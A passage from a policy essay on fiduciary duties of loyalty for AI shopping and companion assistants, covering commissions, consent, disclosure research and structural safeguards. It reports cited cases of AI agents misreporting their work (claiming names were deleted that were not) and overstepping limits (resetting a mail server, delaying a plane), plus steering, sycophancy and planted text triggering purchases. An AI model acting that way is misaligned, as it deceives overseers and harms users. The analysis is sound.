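| Its agent orders the $108 item for a hidden $5 | Breach | Breach | Breach in principle, but groceries would have to wait | Breach, if the agent buys on a large platform |
| Its assistant recommends the item and she buys it herself | Breach, if the system invited her trust | Breach | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
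| The same order, but the terms she accepted mention commissions | Still a breach | Still a breach | Disclosure arguably made; the steering may still be a breach | Still a breach |
| It buys the right item at the right price, then studies the sale to learn a rival's prices | Breach, if she did not authorise it | Unclear | Breach without informed consent | Breach while the record can be linked to her |
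| Its chatbot pleads with her to keep talking | Breach, if it exploits her emotional reliance | Breach, if a retention target shaped the behaviour | Not covered | Not covered |

All four agree in principle about the first case, where the argument for a duty is strongest. The widow handed over the choice and the money, and the provider secretly took a payment to steer the choice. Under ordinary fiduciary remedies, a court could make the provider surrender its $135 even if she could not prove her loss of $216. However, Genasci Smith and colleagues would begin with regulated sectors, so the duty would cover the assistant's handling of her prescriptions or savings before it covered buying her soap.

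If a duty of loyalty depends on delegation, a provider can avoid it by having the assistant propose a purchase and wait for the user to tap "buy". That tap is a real decision for a careful shopper, but someone who approves everything the assistant suggests has in effect delegated the choice. Proposals that limit the duty to delegated actions might not protect that person. A legislature could address this by treating a recommendation as a delegated action when the provider knows that the user almost always accepts.

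The Stanford proposal and Warner's draft concentrate on transactions. They would do little about the last case, a companion app that exploits loneliness, because the user has not asked it to buy or arrange anything. Marks's and Lange's proposals would both cover the app, but a lawyer would first have to show that the app's pleas to the user are exploitative or follow from a commercial target, and are not just a pattern the model learned from its training data.

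### Several companies and no single agent

Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that agency law expects one person to act for another, but many parties shape an AI agent. One company trains the model, another may run it, a third builds the app, and others supply search and payment tools. The user has contracts with only a few of them. If the widow's assistant keeps choosing expensive washing powder, the cause might be the training, the system prompt or a shop's search results, and each company can blame the others.

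Lawmakers have dealt with divided responsibility before. Cheong and colleagues point to the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which imposes duties on advisory firms while coordinating responsibilities among advisers, broker-dealers and the custodians who hold clients' assets. They also suggest shifting the burden of proof to companies that control the relevant evidence. A company can also take on the duty voluntarily. Loyal Agents notes that the business offering an agent can promise its customers limited duties even if the company supplying the model promises nothing.

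The objection is not very strong for commissions, because somebody received the $5 and an investigator can trace it. It is more serious for a bias that entered during training, because the app's maker may not know about it and the developer may have no relationship with the widow. Marks's rule would still make the deployer liable to her, which gives her one company to sue but may punish the wrong one. Lange's rule is fairer to the companies but harder for her to use, since she would have to find out which company controlled what.

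### Can an AI agent keep a fiduciary's promises?

Cheong and colleagues also argue that AI agents cannot carry out a fiduciary's duties at all. Their evidence includes an agent that told a researcher it had deleted certain names that were still in its working context, and another that reset an entire mail server to delete one email. The number of tokens a model used on the same coding task, and therefore the cost, varied by up to 30 times between runs. A model's account of its reasoning may not match how it reached the answer. Software also has no income, reputation or freedom to lose, so the threat of liability can't deter it the way it deters a human agent.

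Newer models may make some of these mistakes less often, but a company could owe a duty of loyalty even if they didn't. Marks, Lange, and Genasci Smith and colleagues would all place the duties on a company. Warner's June draft places them on the agent, which it defines as software. But it also requires the provider to take reasonable measures to make the agent comply, and holds the provider responsible for a pattern of violations. A company can refuse commissions, keep records, test its product and pay damages, even if its software cannot. Banks are fiduciaries for some customers even though their computers make errors. The mistakes matter more for how a company may perform the duty. For example, a provider could not meet its duty of candour by letting the assistant explain its own choices, because the explanation might be wrong. It would have to disclose its contracts and how its ranking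 works.

Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, answer the objection more bluntly. They argue that if AI companies understand their products too poorly to make them loyal, that is a reason not to deploy the products, rather than a reason not to regulate them. This is persuasive for an agent that invests someone's savings, but less so for an imperfect assistant that gets groceries for a housebound man who has no better way to get them. A workable duty would have to distinguish a mistake from a choice that somebody paid for, much as Aguirre and colleagues suggest.

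Some tampering would fall under a duty of care instead of a duty of loyalty. Davis Wright Tremaine expects sellers to try to influence agents directly, and warns that some may plant text to trigger unauthorised purchases. A provider that earned nothing from such a trick has not been disloyal, but it may have been careless. The bill doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority.

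Too much loyalty could be dangerous as well. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an assistant whose user had promised to dine with both his wife and the secretary-general on the same evening. The assistant delayed the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues reply that a loyal assistant should reflect its user's values, including concern for others, within firm ethical limits. Similarly, a lawyer has a fiduciary duty to put her client first but may not bribe a judge for him.

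### Losses too small for a lawsuit

A $216 claim is too small to justify hiring a lawyer, and Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that private lawsuits alone would not hold providers to account. This problem is most serious for Marks, who relies on courts. Class actions could combine many small claims, but many American consumer contracts require customers to bring disputes one at a time before a private arbitrator.

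Warner's draft avoids much of this problem by having the FTC enforce it and counting each affected user as a separate violation. The FTC can already seek more than $50,000 for each knowing violation of one of its rules. If the company had a one in ten chance of being caught, it would take a $135 million penalty to make steering 100,000 widows unprofitable. That is $1,350 per widow, far below the FTC's limit. Raising the chance of being caught above zero is harder, because the FTC would first have to learn that something was wrong.

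Sales of high-expense annuities fell after the 2016 proposal, which suggests that a duty can also have some effect before anyone enforces it. But the firms that sold annuities had compliance departments and were used to such duties, so a young AI company might not react the same way.

### Who would pay for loyalty?

Davis Wright Tremaine expects the bill's duties to push providers away from behavioural advertising and toward subscriptions, flat fees or sponsorship by businesses. Aguirre and colleagues recommended a similar change in 2020, so that a provider's income would depend on whether people use the assistant and not on what the assistant does. They also worried that loyal assistants would go mainly to people who could afford them. Like any subscription, their proposal would give the provider a reason to keep the user, so it suits a shopping assistant better than a companion.

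The money at stake could be considerable. Owens and Law report that Walmart's chief executive told investors in April that shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent roughly 35% more than those who didn't. This doesn't show that Sparky caused the extra spending, because people planning a big shop may be more likely to use it, but the figure helps explain why a retailer would resist a duty to recommend less.

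OpenAI, which runs the largest free assistant, would so far lose little money if a duty of loyalty required it to give up advertising. Its annualised advertising revenue of $3 billion comes to about $2.50 for each of ChatGPT's weekly users. If the company met its goal of $100 billion by 2030, the figure would be about $83 for each of today's users, and the revenue would be much harder to replace. Genasci Smith and colleagues similarly think technical standards will be harder to fix once business models depend on the absence of protections.

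A duty of loyalty need not end advertising. Lange's version lets a company make money as long as it does not put its own interests ahead of the user's, and a labelled ad below an honest answer could pass that test for most people. Warner's draft is stricter because it bans using a user's data for advertising. If ChatGPT acted as someone's agent on a large platform, OpenAI probably could not use what it learned there to choose that person's ads. The companies most affected would be those that want to act as a person's agent and also sell advertisers access to that person.

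### When engagement is part of the training

A regulator can ban a financial adviser's commission and leave her advice in place, because the two are separate. Lange doubts that an AI company can separate its interests so neatly. User retention figures are closely tied to an assistant's training goals, and current methods struggle to separate them. Lange's rule would require a company to stop the conflicted activity if it could neither remove the conflict nor keep it from affecting the assistant. Critics could fairly object that such a duty is impractical as law, because most commercial assistants would breach it from the first day.

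However, the objection combines two problems that a company can treat differently. Models learn to flatter because the people who rate their answers like agreement. A charity that trained an assistant in the usual way would have the same problem. No company can yet remove flattery completely, so the law should require only competent efforts. But a company can choose not to let renewal rates and minutes of use influence training.

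A duty of loyalty could forbid a provider from training or adjusting its assistant to increase retention, without requiring it to eliminate all flattery. This would matter most to people who use an assistant for companionship. The provider would still profit when a lonely man renewed his subscription, but it could no longer reward the model for behavior that had kept him subscribed.

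## Can a dependent user consent to the conflict, and who judges the user's interest?

Senator Warner's draft bill would not let users waive an AI agent's duties. Fiduciary law usually lets clients consent to a conflict of interest. A client may know that her adviser earns a commission and still think the advice is worth having, and a rule that ignored her decision would treat her like a child. But her consent excuses the adviser only if it is valid.

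### What a valid waiver requires

American trust and agency law generally sets four conditions for valid consent to a conflict. The beneficiary must know the material facts, be able to understand them, and agree without improper pressure, and the fiduciary must deal fairly with her. In agency law, her consent has to cover a particular transaction, or a specified type of transaction that she could reasonably expect, so she can't consent in advance to every future conflict.

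The Securities and Exchange Commission regulates American investment advisers. Its guidance in the Federal Register (2019) requires them to eliminate any conflict that might bias their advice, even unconsciously, or at least to disclose it fully. If the client gives informed consent, the conflict itself no longer breaches the adviser's duty, but the adviser must still act in the client's best interest. An adviser can't rely on consent if he should have realised that the client did not understand the conflict.

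Under a similar rule, even if the hypothetical widow agreed to the $5 commissions, her provider could not steer her to the $108 item. The SEC lets advisers recommend a more expensive product for a good reason, but the sponsored item is no better than the $100 one.

| Condition | The widow, whose capacity fluctuates | A lonely man whose capacity is intact |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the facts | May forget them before the next purchase | Yes, if the provider discloses them |
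| Understands them | On good days | Yes |
| Agrees freely | Uncertain, if she accepts whatever the assistant proposes | Doubtful, if he fears losing the companion |
| Can withdraw later | Not if she has forgotten that she agreed | Yes in law, though it may feel like ending a friendship |
| Gets a fair deal | No, she pays $8 extra for nothing | Depends on what he gets for his money |

The lonely man may struggle to refuse consent if the companion he is afraid to lose is the one asking for it. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* notes that doctors and teachers can't set and revise the terms of their relationships alone, whereas a developer designs the relationship and keeps control of it afterwards. Still, the man may know exactly how the company profits from him and prefer to keep the app. His choice deserves respect if he makes it outside the chat, has time to think, and will find the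 companion just as friendly if he refuses.

Even a fully informed widow would have little reason to agree to the steering. Suppose the provider offers to drop her $96 annual fee if she accepts it. To replace that income, the provider must steer about 21% of her purchases, which costs her $154. Steering always costs her more than it earns the provider, so no rate of steering leaves both better off. She might still accept if she could not afford $8 a month, but she could not tell what the "free" service would cost her from a disclosure that left out the rate of steering.

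### What disclosure does to advisers and clients

A user can waive a conflict of interest only if it has been disclosed, but disclosure can backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore argued in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosure can lead advisers to give more biased advice, while clients fail to discount the advice enough.

They tested this with jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested its value to estimators, who saw it for about ten seconds from a distance. The estimators earned more when their guesses were accurate. Some advisers also earned more when the estimators guessed accurately, but others earned more when the estimators guessed too high. Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the results for 147 students and six jars worth $18.16 on average.

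| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value suggested by advisers | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimators' average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimators' average earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4, but estimators adjusted their estimates only about $2.50 further from it. Their errors rose by a statistically significant amount, while the fall in their earnings narrowly missed significance. One flaw in the study is that people tended to undervalue the jars, so some inflated advice happened to be close to the truth.

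A second experiment, with 261 people and four Pittsburgh houses, avoided that problem. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand suggested $255,394. Estimators discounted the disclosed advice significantly this time, but they still earned less than those who were not told about the conflict, according to Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*.

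The researchers proposed two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect clients to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. In a follow-up described by Loewenstein and colleagues, people judged biased advice less unethical when a disclosure came first. The evidence for exaggeration was more mixed, because a smaller group of advisers toned down their advice after disclosure.

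Disclosure can also make clients more compliant. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain had people choose between two dice lotteries, one of which 98% had preferred in a pre-test. Some advisers would win a prize only if the chooser took the worse lottery. Among the 76 choosers whose conflicted advisers recommended the worse lottery, 53% complied when the conflict was hidden and 81% when the adviser disclosed it. Those told of the conflict trusted the advice less, but felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing.

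Some evidence conflicts with this. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review experiments in which disclosure reduced bias because advisers had a reputation to protect, clients could punish them, or professional norms put clients first. They argue that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Cain is defending his own research, but the argument fits AI assistants well, because an assistant that steers users through emphasis and omission tells no detectable lie. A later replication of the house experiment again found more biased advice after disclosure, but little or no effect on clients' estimates. When the researcher combined the two studies, disclosure still left clients financially worse off. A separate experiment on financial advice found no increase in bias, and disclosure harmed the adviser instead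 of the client.

*Keeping a Clean Reputation*, by Deck and Tracy, suggests that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. That competition offers little protection to a blind man who would need weeks to set up a different assistant.

### Does disclosure work better with a chatbot?

As far as anyone knows, a language model doesn't feel guilt that disclosing a conflict could relieve. Moral licensing could still affect the employees who write the model's instructions, because they may think a "sponsored" label makes it acceptable to push users harder. None of these studies tested this.

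The fuller disclosure tested in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) worked much better than the labels Salvi and colleagues put on sponsored books. In the 2026 study, a chatbot argued for a policy in short conversations with 1,500 British adults. It moved their opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 with no disclosure and by 13.1 points with a label identifying it as AI. When people also saw its instructions, including the order to conceal its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

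The difference may come from the subject, since people can have political loyalties that they don't have about unfamiliar books. It may also come from what was disclosed. The label "Sponsored" shows a shopper that someone paid, whereas the instructions show her what the chatbot has been told to do to her. Even so, half the effect remained, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that people may stop noticing such a disclosure with repeated use.

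A warning may do less against flattery. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot told to take their side. A banner saying the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong slightly lowered their trust. It did not reliably change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. They felt just as understood and cared for with the banner, which matters for someone who uses a chatbot because he is lonely.

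Some changes to the setting could make consent more reliable. Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, found that people discount advice more when they learn that the law requires the disclosure, because they no longer take it as a sign of honesty. Sah and colleagues found that people felt less pressure to comply when the disclosure came from an outside source, when they decided in private, and when they could change their minds later. A provider could therefore send the lonely man a letter from an independent body and give him a week to answer. A week's delay might not help the widow, because she might forget the letter.

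### Capacity depends on the decision

The law assesses a person's capacity for each decision rather than once and for all. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person can make a particular decision if she can understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate a choice. The law presumes that she has capacity, and an unwise choice does not by itself show that she lacks it. American states use their own tests, which also vary with the type of decision.

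The widow may therefore be able to choose between two soaps but not to weigh a year of hidden commissions, or she may be able to do both in the morning but neither by evening. In English law, a contract generally binds someone who lacked capacity unless the other side knew or should have known about the incapacity. This rule protects an honest shopkeeper who meets her once, but it also gives a provider with months of her conversations a reason not to look too closely at her capacity. A court might still decide that such a provider should have known.

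Consent she gave while well is harder to judge, because she may have accepted commissions expecting to check the prices herself. Once she can't, the same waiver exposes her to a risk she never agreed to. An ordinary agent's authority traditionally ends when the person who gave it loses capacity, unless she signed a durable power of attorney. By analogy, a waiver should lapse if nobody can renew it for her.

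### Who can decide with her or for her

| Arrangement | What the other person can do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | Make decisions that a court has assigned | The user loses rights, and courts may supervise poorly |
| Power of attorney | Act within powers the user granted while capable | Nobody routinely checks the accounts |
| Supported decision-making | Explain options and help the user decide for herself | The supporter may quietly make the choice |
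| Trusted contact | Receive a call about suspected exploitation | No power to act, and the company decides when to call |

Each arrangement brings in another person who may have a conflict of interest. April Parks, a professional guardian in Nevada, pleaded guilty to exploiting the older people in her care and in 2019 was sentenced to 16 to 40 years in prison. Anthony Marshall held a power of attorney for his mother, the philanthropist Brooke Astor, who had Alzheimer's disease. In 2009 a New York jury convicted him of crimes that included giving himself about $1 million in retroactive pay for managing her money.

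A guardian or attorney is also a fiduciary, so neither can waive the provider's conflict just to save trouble. They would need a reason to think the arrangement is good for the widow. They would also need to know how often the assistant steers her and the prices of the items it passes over, which few providers would volunteer.

Supported decision-making, which Texas wrote into law in 2015, leaves the decision with the user. It would suit the widow on many days, when her daughter could explain the commission in plain words and ask her what she wants. But an outsider may find it hard to tell help from pressure. The assistant might also become her main supporter, since it is always available and explains things patiently. The party with the conflict would then be helping her decide whether to accept that conflict.

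American brokers use the lightest of these arrangements. Since 2018 their regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, has required firms to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact for each individual customer's account. The customer can decline to name one. The firm may call the contact if it suspects exploitation or is concerned about the customer's health. It may also temporarily hold a suspicious withdrawal by a customer who is 65 or over, or whose impairment leaves her unable to protect her own interests.

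An AI provider could easily copy this, and a call to the widow's daughter might stop a $5,000 payment to a swindler. Such calls would do little about the $8 overcharges, because the provider would have to report itself. If the provider called the wrong relative, it could also alert a thief that she has become confused. The most isolated users may have nobody to name.

### Best interests, or will and preferences?

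Traditional guardianship law requires whoever decides for the widow to do what is best for her. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, is based instead on her own choices. It recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires states to support them in using it. Safeguards must respect the person's "rights, will and preferences" and be free of conflict of interest and undue influence.

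In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention said that states should replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making. It said that if nobody can establish what a person wants, others should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not their view of her best interests. Several governments reject this reading as too strict, and the United States has signed the convention but not ratified it. Critics object that some people can't form or express a choice even with help, and that following a preference produced by illness or manipulation may amount to abandoning them. Supporters answer that the "best interests" standard has long let relatives and institutions override disabled people for their own convenience.

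The two standards overlap more than the dispute suggests. English law requires anyone judging a person's best interests to consider that person's past and present wishes. The standards diverge when the person wants something that the people around her think is bad for her.

Suppose the widow's assistant sells her a short story each morning, read in the style of an old radio show, for $2. She laughs at it every day and has forgotten it by noon. Her daughter calculates that the stories cost $730 a year and calls them a waste. The widow was thrifty all her life and would once have agreed.

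The philosopher Ronald Dworkin would give priority to the widow's earlier values, which he thought express a person's idea of a good life better than passing pleasures do. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that this sacrifices the person who exists now to an earlier self who could not foresee what she would enjoy. Dresser's argument is stronger here because the widow can afford the stories and they harm nobody. Her daughter may sincerely worry about the money, but she may also inherit whatever her mother doesn't spend.

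That does not make the provider a fit judge. It earns the $730, and it may have created the habit by offering the story whenever she seemed low. An independent person could ask whether she enjoys the story as much when the assistant has not been promoting it, and whether she would enjoy a free recording just as much. If she would, she can save the $730 without losing the pleasure. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) suggests that a fiduciary assistant could refuse a request when a conflict is harmful enough, and explain why, but refusing the story outright would protect her money by taking away something she likes.

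### A procedure for building a loyal assistant

Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, turn fiduciary duties into six steps for designing or auditing an AI system:

1. **Context.** Identify the setting, its purpose and its rules.
2. **Principals.** Decide whose interests the system serves.
3. **Interests.** Find out what is best for them in that setting.
4. **Aggregation.** Combine their interests if they conflict.
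5. **Loyalty.** Align the system with the result and remove the operator's conflicts.
6. **Care.** Meet the standard of competence that the setting requires.

The first step is hard to apply to the widow, whose assistant does her shopping, pays her bills and keeps her company in the evening. A good shopping agent saves her money, while a good companion might encourage her to spend it on lunch with a friend. The second step is easier, because the widow, not her daughter, is the principal, even if the daughter pays for the subscription.

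The third step is the hardest. A designer might infer what she values from what she does, but Benthall and Shekman warn that many different goals can explain the same behaviour, and that the method fails when people act irrationally. People may want a fiduciary because they can't act in their own interest. Asking her is better, but the wording of the question can change her answer. Measures of well-being may be too general to settle a question about soap. The law can supply a reasonable-person standard, as it does for trustees who invest, but under that standard the morning story would probably count as waste.

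They also discuss how much weight to give the future. In the formula they use, the value of an action *a* in situation *s* is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + β × E[*V*(*s*′)]

where *r* is the immediate benefit, E[*V*(*s*′)] is the expected value of what follows, and β, between 0 and 1, measures patience. Suppose the story is worth 2 to the widow today and the money saved would be worth 3 next year. With β at 0.6, saving is worth 1.8 and she should buy the story. With β at 0.9, it is worth 2.7 and she should save. Benthall and Shekman suggest that a fiduciary might advise people as if they were more patient than they are. That is sensible for a 30-year-old with a pension to build, but an 82-year-old with a progressive illness may be right to prefer today.

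Aggregation normally involves several people, whose interests a fiduciary must balance without favouring itself. The widow's case raises the same problem with only one person, because her past and present wishes conflict. Benthall and Shekman propose letting some outcomes stay unranked, which is honest but doesn't settle whether the assistant should play the story.

The last two steps, loyalty and care, give firmer guidance. Loyalty combines a general ban on conflicts with specific rules, such as collecting no more data than the task needs. For care, they imagine a social media company that defends an addictive product by saying that engagement shows what users want. A court could call that negligent given the research on addiction, and the same reasoning would defeat a provider's claim that the widow's daily purchases prove her interests. They also advise against letting a system keep learning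 people's goals while it serves them, because it could influence the behaviour it learns from. They regard their questions as necessary but never sufficient for compliance.

### Finding impairment without exploiting it

An assistant can't adapt to the widow's capacity without some evidence of it. Repeated questions, duplicate orders and missed bills are useful signs, but collecting them means monitoring every user.

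The results would also contain many errors. Suppose 2% of a million users have a serious impairment, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of people with one and 90% of those without. It would flag 18,000 impaired users and 98,000 others, so about five flags in six would be wrong. A provider that restricted all those accounts would insult and inconvenience many capable people, and it would still miss 2,000 who needed help.

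The correct flags would be valuable to anyone who wanted easy customers. In 2007 *The New York Times* reported that the data company infoUSA had advertised a list called "Suffering Seniors", of 4.7 million people with cancer or Alzheimer's disease. An assistant's record could be far more precise, showing even the hour when a particular woman gets confused. Under the duties that Benthall and Shekman describe, a provider should collect as little of this information as possible and may not use it for its own benefit. But the duty of care also obliges a provider to look for harm, which favors collecting more.

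Some protections don't require judging anyone's health. An assistant could tell every user, "You ordered this yesterday. Do you want another?" It could also let people name a trusted contact or set a spending limit while they are well. These measures would catch duplicate orders and large losses, but would not show whether the widow still understands the $5 commission. A provider that relied on her consent would have to keep testing her understanding, which it could avoid by taking no commission.

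## Which structural commitments would stop the steering?

A structural commitment is a binding arrangement of revenue, organisation or ownership that removes or contains a provider's motive to steer users, such as taking no commission. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Benjamin Lange draws on fiduciary law for an order in which to choose among such measures. A provider must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict by keeping it from affecting decisions about users. If that also fails, it must stop the activity that creates the conflict.

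Companies have a reason to start by neutralising a conflict, because they can then keep the money, but Lange's order doesn't allow them to start there. Under that order, labels and internal barriers would not be enough for the hypothetical widow's provider, because it could refuse the $5 that sellers pay it. Its interest in keeping her as a customer is harder to remove, because any company that charges her has that interest.

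### Eliminating the payment

The most direct commitment is to accept no payment from anyone who gains from what a dependent user chooses. This would cost the widow's provider $135 a year, which someone could make up or the provider could go without. The table shows what she pays above the ordinary price of her goods.

| Arrangement | Widow pays a year | Public or insurer pays | Provider receives | Sellers gain |
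|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 a month, with steering | $312 | $0 | $231 | $81 |
| $8 a month, no commissions | $96 | $0 | $96 | $0 |
| $19.25 a month, no commissions | $231 | $0 | $231 | $0 |
| Public or insurer funding | $0 | $231 | $231 | $0 |

A provider could refuse commissions on purchases by dependent users only. If these users made up 2% of its customers and everyone shared the cost, each customer would pay an extra $2.70 a year. But the provider would have to work out which users are dependent, and would get many wrong. It could instead offer a setting that lets anyone turn off commissions on their purchases without giving a reason. Careful shoppers would probably use it first, leaving the provider to earn its commissions from people who had not understood the setting. Refusing commissions on all users' purchases would avoid both problems but cost the provider the most.

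Sellers could get round a ban on commissions by paying the provider's sister company or buying overpriced consulting from the provider. The provider could also buy a washing powder brand and recommend it. The commitment therefore has to cover anything of value given to the provider or its affiliates, as well as the provider's own goods. A company like Amazon could hardly meet it without separating its shopping assistant from its shop.

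A flat fee removes the conflict over sellers only if the company stops taking sellers' money. ChatGPT's Go plan charges a fee and still carries ads. People on the free plan can turn ads off, but OpenAI then gives them fewer messages and may withhold tools such as image generation. That might suit a woman who sends a few messages a day. But when she reaches the limit, a banner may offer her more access if she turns ads back on, and she could accept with one tap and forget that she had. A provider could prevent this by delaying the change by a day, or by telling a relative of her choice about it.

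If a public programme or health insurer paid the fee, covering a million widows would cost it $231 million a year and save them a total of $312 million. But the payer may also have a conflict of interest. An insurer saves money when a patient doesn't see a specialist, and American insurers that receive a fixed sum for each Medicare patient already have this incentive. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general estimated that 13% of the advance approval requests refused by large insurers of this kind had met Medicare's coverage rules. A payer should therefore have no say in the assistant's instructions, and the user should be able to take the funding to another provider.

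A non-profit provider has no shareholders, but it can still take commissions. AARP, the American non-profit for people over 50, earns more from royalties than from members' dues. Most of those royalties come from an insurer that uses AARP's name on its health plans. A non-profit may also change its legal form, as OpenAI has done since it was founded as a non-profit in 2015. Few charities could afford to train a leading model, so most would have to rent one from a company, and donors or members would pay for it.

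The user or a relative could also choose an independent assistant from a company that sells nothing else. The user would pay a fee and spend time setting it up. Shops would lose some control over what customers see, and may resist. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 to stop Perplexity's shopping agent from operating on Amazon's site. Senator Warner's bill would limit a large platform's power to block such agents, but wouldn't stop a shop from paying an agent's maker for favourable treatment. In 2022 Google paid Apple about $20 billion to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, and the maker of a popular independent assistant could receive similar offers.

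### Neutralising what remains

A provider can keep its commercial interests away from the model by using software to remove sponsors' names and commission rates from a list of products before it reaches the model. The assistants tested by Wu and colleagues could favour the paying airlines only because their instructions identified which airlines were paying. ChatGPT already works partly this way, since it can't see the ads below its replies unless the user shares one with it.

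This barrier requires some engineering work from the provider. It also makes disclosure harder, because the model has no information about who pays to give the user. A separate program would have to add the disclosure notice, and the model should answer "I don't know" if the user asks whether anyone paid. A provider could evade the barrier by giving the model a "quality score" that secretly includes the commission, or by dropping unsponsored products from the list. The ranking software therefore needs the same restriction as the model. Training needs it too, because a model rewarded for past sponsored sales could learn which brands to favour even if no products are labelled as sponsored.

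Lange recommends separating the teams responsible for engagement and retention from those that make decisions affecting users. Independent reviewers would examine training, and the company would record the reasons for its decisions and name the people responsible. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that regulators require a similar separation of staff who optimise ads from staff who align the model. It also calls for an explicit ban on paid influence over answers. These measures would duplicate work and slow decisions at the company.

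This kind of separation reduced bias at investment banks but did not remove it. In 2003, ten banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges that banking business had influenced their analysts' stock recommendations. The settlement separated analysts from bankers and stopped the banks from basing analysts' pay on banking revenue. The economist Ohad Kadan and colleagues reported in 2009 that analysts were no longer more likely to give favourable ratings to their own bank's clients, but were still reluctant to give those clients bad ones. Recommendations overall also became less informative.

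An AI company could organise its teams as the banks do and still fail to stop the steering if both teams used the same measure of success. Engineers who never meet the advertising staff will still serve their interests if they train the model to increase daily use. Lange therefore makes these commitments conditional on engineers finding a way to separate engagement from what the model learns to do.

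Employees' pay can undermine the separation too. Wells Fargo, an American bank, set aggressive sales targets for branch staff, who opened many accounts without customers' permission. The bank dropped the targets after regulators fined it in 2016. An AI provider could base bonuses on completed tasks and upheld complaints instead of minutes of use or sponsored sales. But staff who own shares would still have an interest in the company's revenue. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recorded $2.2 billion of stock-based pay in the first half of 2026 for about 5,300 people. That is about $415,000 each on average over six months, so a rule about bonuses would remove only part of the incentive. With such a rule, the company could also lose staff who prefer a rival's bonuses.

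Spending limits work without changing the provider's motives. A cap on total spending would miss the widow's small overcharges, so a cap on price differences would suit her better. For example, the assistant could need approval from a person she has chosen before paying more than $2 above the price of the cheapest equivalent item. Without approval, it could not buy the $108 item, and steering 27 purchases a year could cost her at most $54. The approver would have to deal with the requests, and the widow might occasionally wait for something she likes. The provider could weaken the cap by deciding that a powder with a different scent has no equivalent.

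Easy exit would most help the blind man who stays with a bad assistant because a new one would take weeks to set up. The provider would export his orders, contacts, prescriptions and preferences in a form that a rival could load, and stop charging him as soon as he left. Both companies would pay for the technical work, and he would face a privacy risk, because a thief who got into his account could export the same file. A provider could technically comply by handing over years of raw conversations without the settings and summaries that made the assistant useful. People may rarely use even a smooth system. Since 2013 a British scheme has moved bank accounts, including regular payments, within seven working days, but customers switch only about a million accounts in a typical year. The widow would not switch unless somebody noticed the overcharges.

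### Ceasing to sell

A provider can also stop selling in situations where people are likely to decide badly. It might make no paid offers when a user is grieving, keeps repeating a question or is trying to cancel. The 20 November version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), for example, excludes ads from conversations that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, including attachment that displaces human support. It also excludes them from conversations about a real person's loneliness, grief, coercion or serious financial hardship.

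The provider loses the ad revenue from those conversations, and users may miss a useful offer. They need not lose any help, because the assistant can still find a bereaved woman an affordable undertaker without the provider taking money from one. But the provider has to judge what each conversation is about, and it earns more if it excludes fewer conversations. Under OpenAI's policy, a passing reference to an excluded topic doesn't necessarily make a conversation ineligible for ads. The policy also applies to conversations rather than people, so a man who talked about his loneliness on Monday may see an ad when he asks about headphones on Tuesday.

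Lange's last step can require much more than a pause in advertising. If a company can't stop renewal rates from shaping how its companion behaves, it would have to stop using those rates or stop offering the companion for profit. But ending the service altogether could hurt the people this step is meant to protect. In November 2025 the companion app Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended chats, after a short period of daily limits. A similar cut-off might leave a housebound man without his main companion. A provider should therefore stop the activity that makes exploiting him profitable, and keep the rest running until he finds something else.

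### OpenAI's principles and its changing rules

OpenAI has published more detailed promises about advertising than most companies, so its record is a good test of what voluntary promises are worth. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published on 16 January, set out five principles:

1. Advertising supports the company's mission by making AI more accessible.
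2. Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and are always separate and clearly labelled.
3. Conversations stay private from advertisers, and OpenAI never sells them users' data.
4. Users can turn off personalisation, clear their ad data and choose a way to avoid ads.
5. OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue.

It also said that ads in the coming test would appear below answers, but not for under-18s or near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". The detailed rules came later, and their changelog follows.

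| Version in 2026 | Change | Compared with January |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, March | First publication of the ad policies | Starting point for the detailed rules |
| 1.1, April | Medical, legal and financial advice no longer blocked by default; sensitive conversations still excluded | Looser |
| 1.2, May | New section on how OpenAI reviews ads and responds to violations | More detail |
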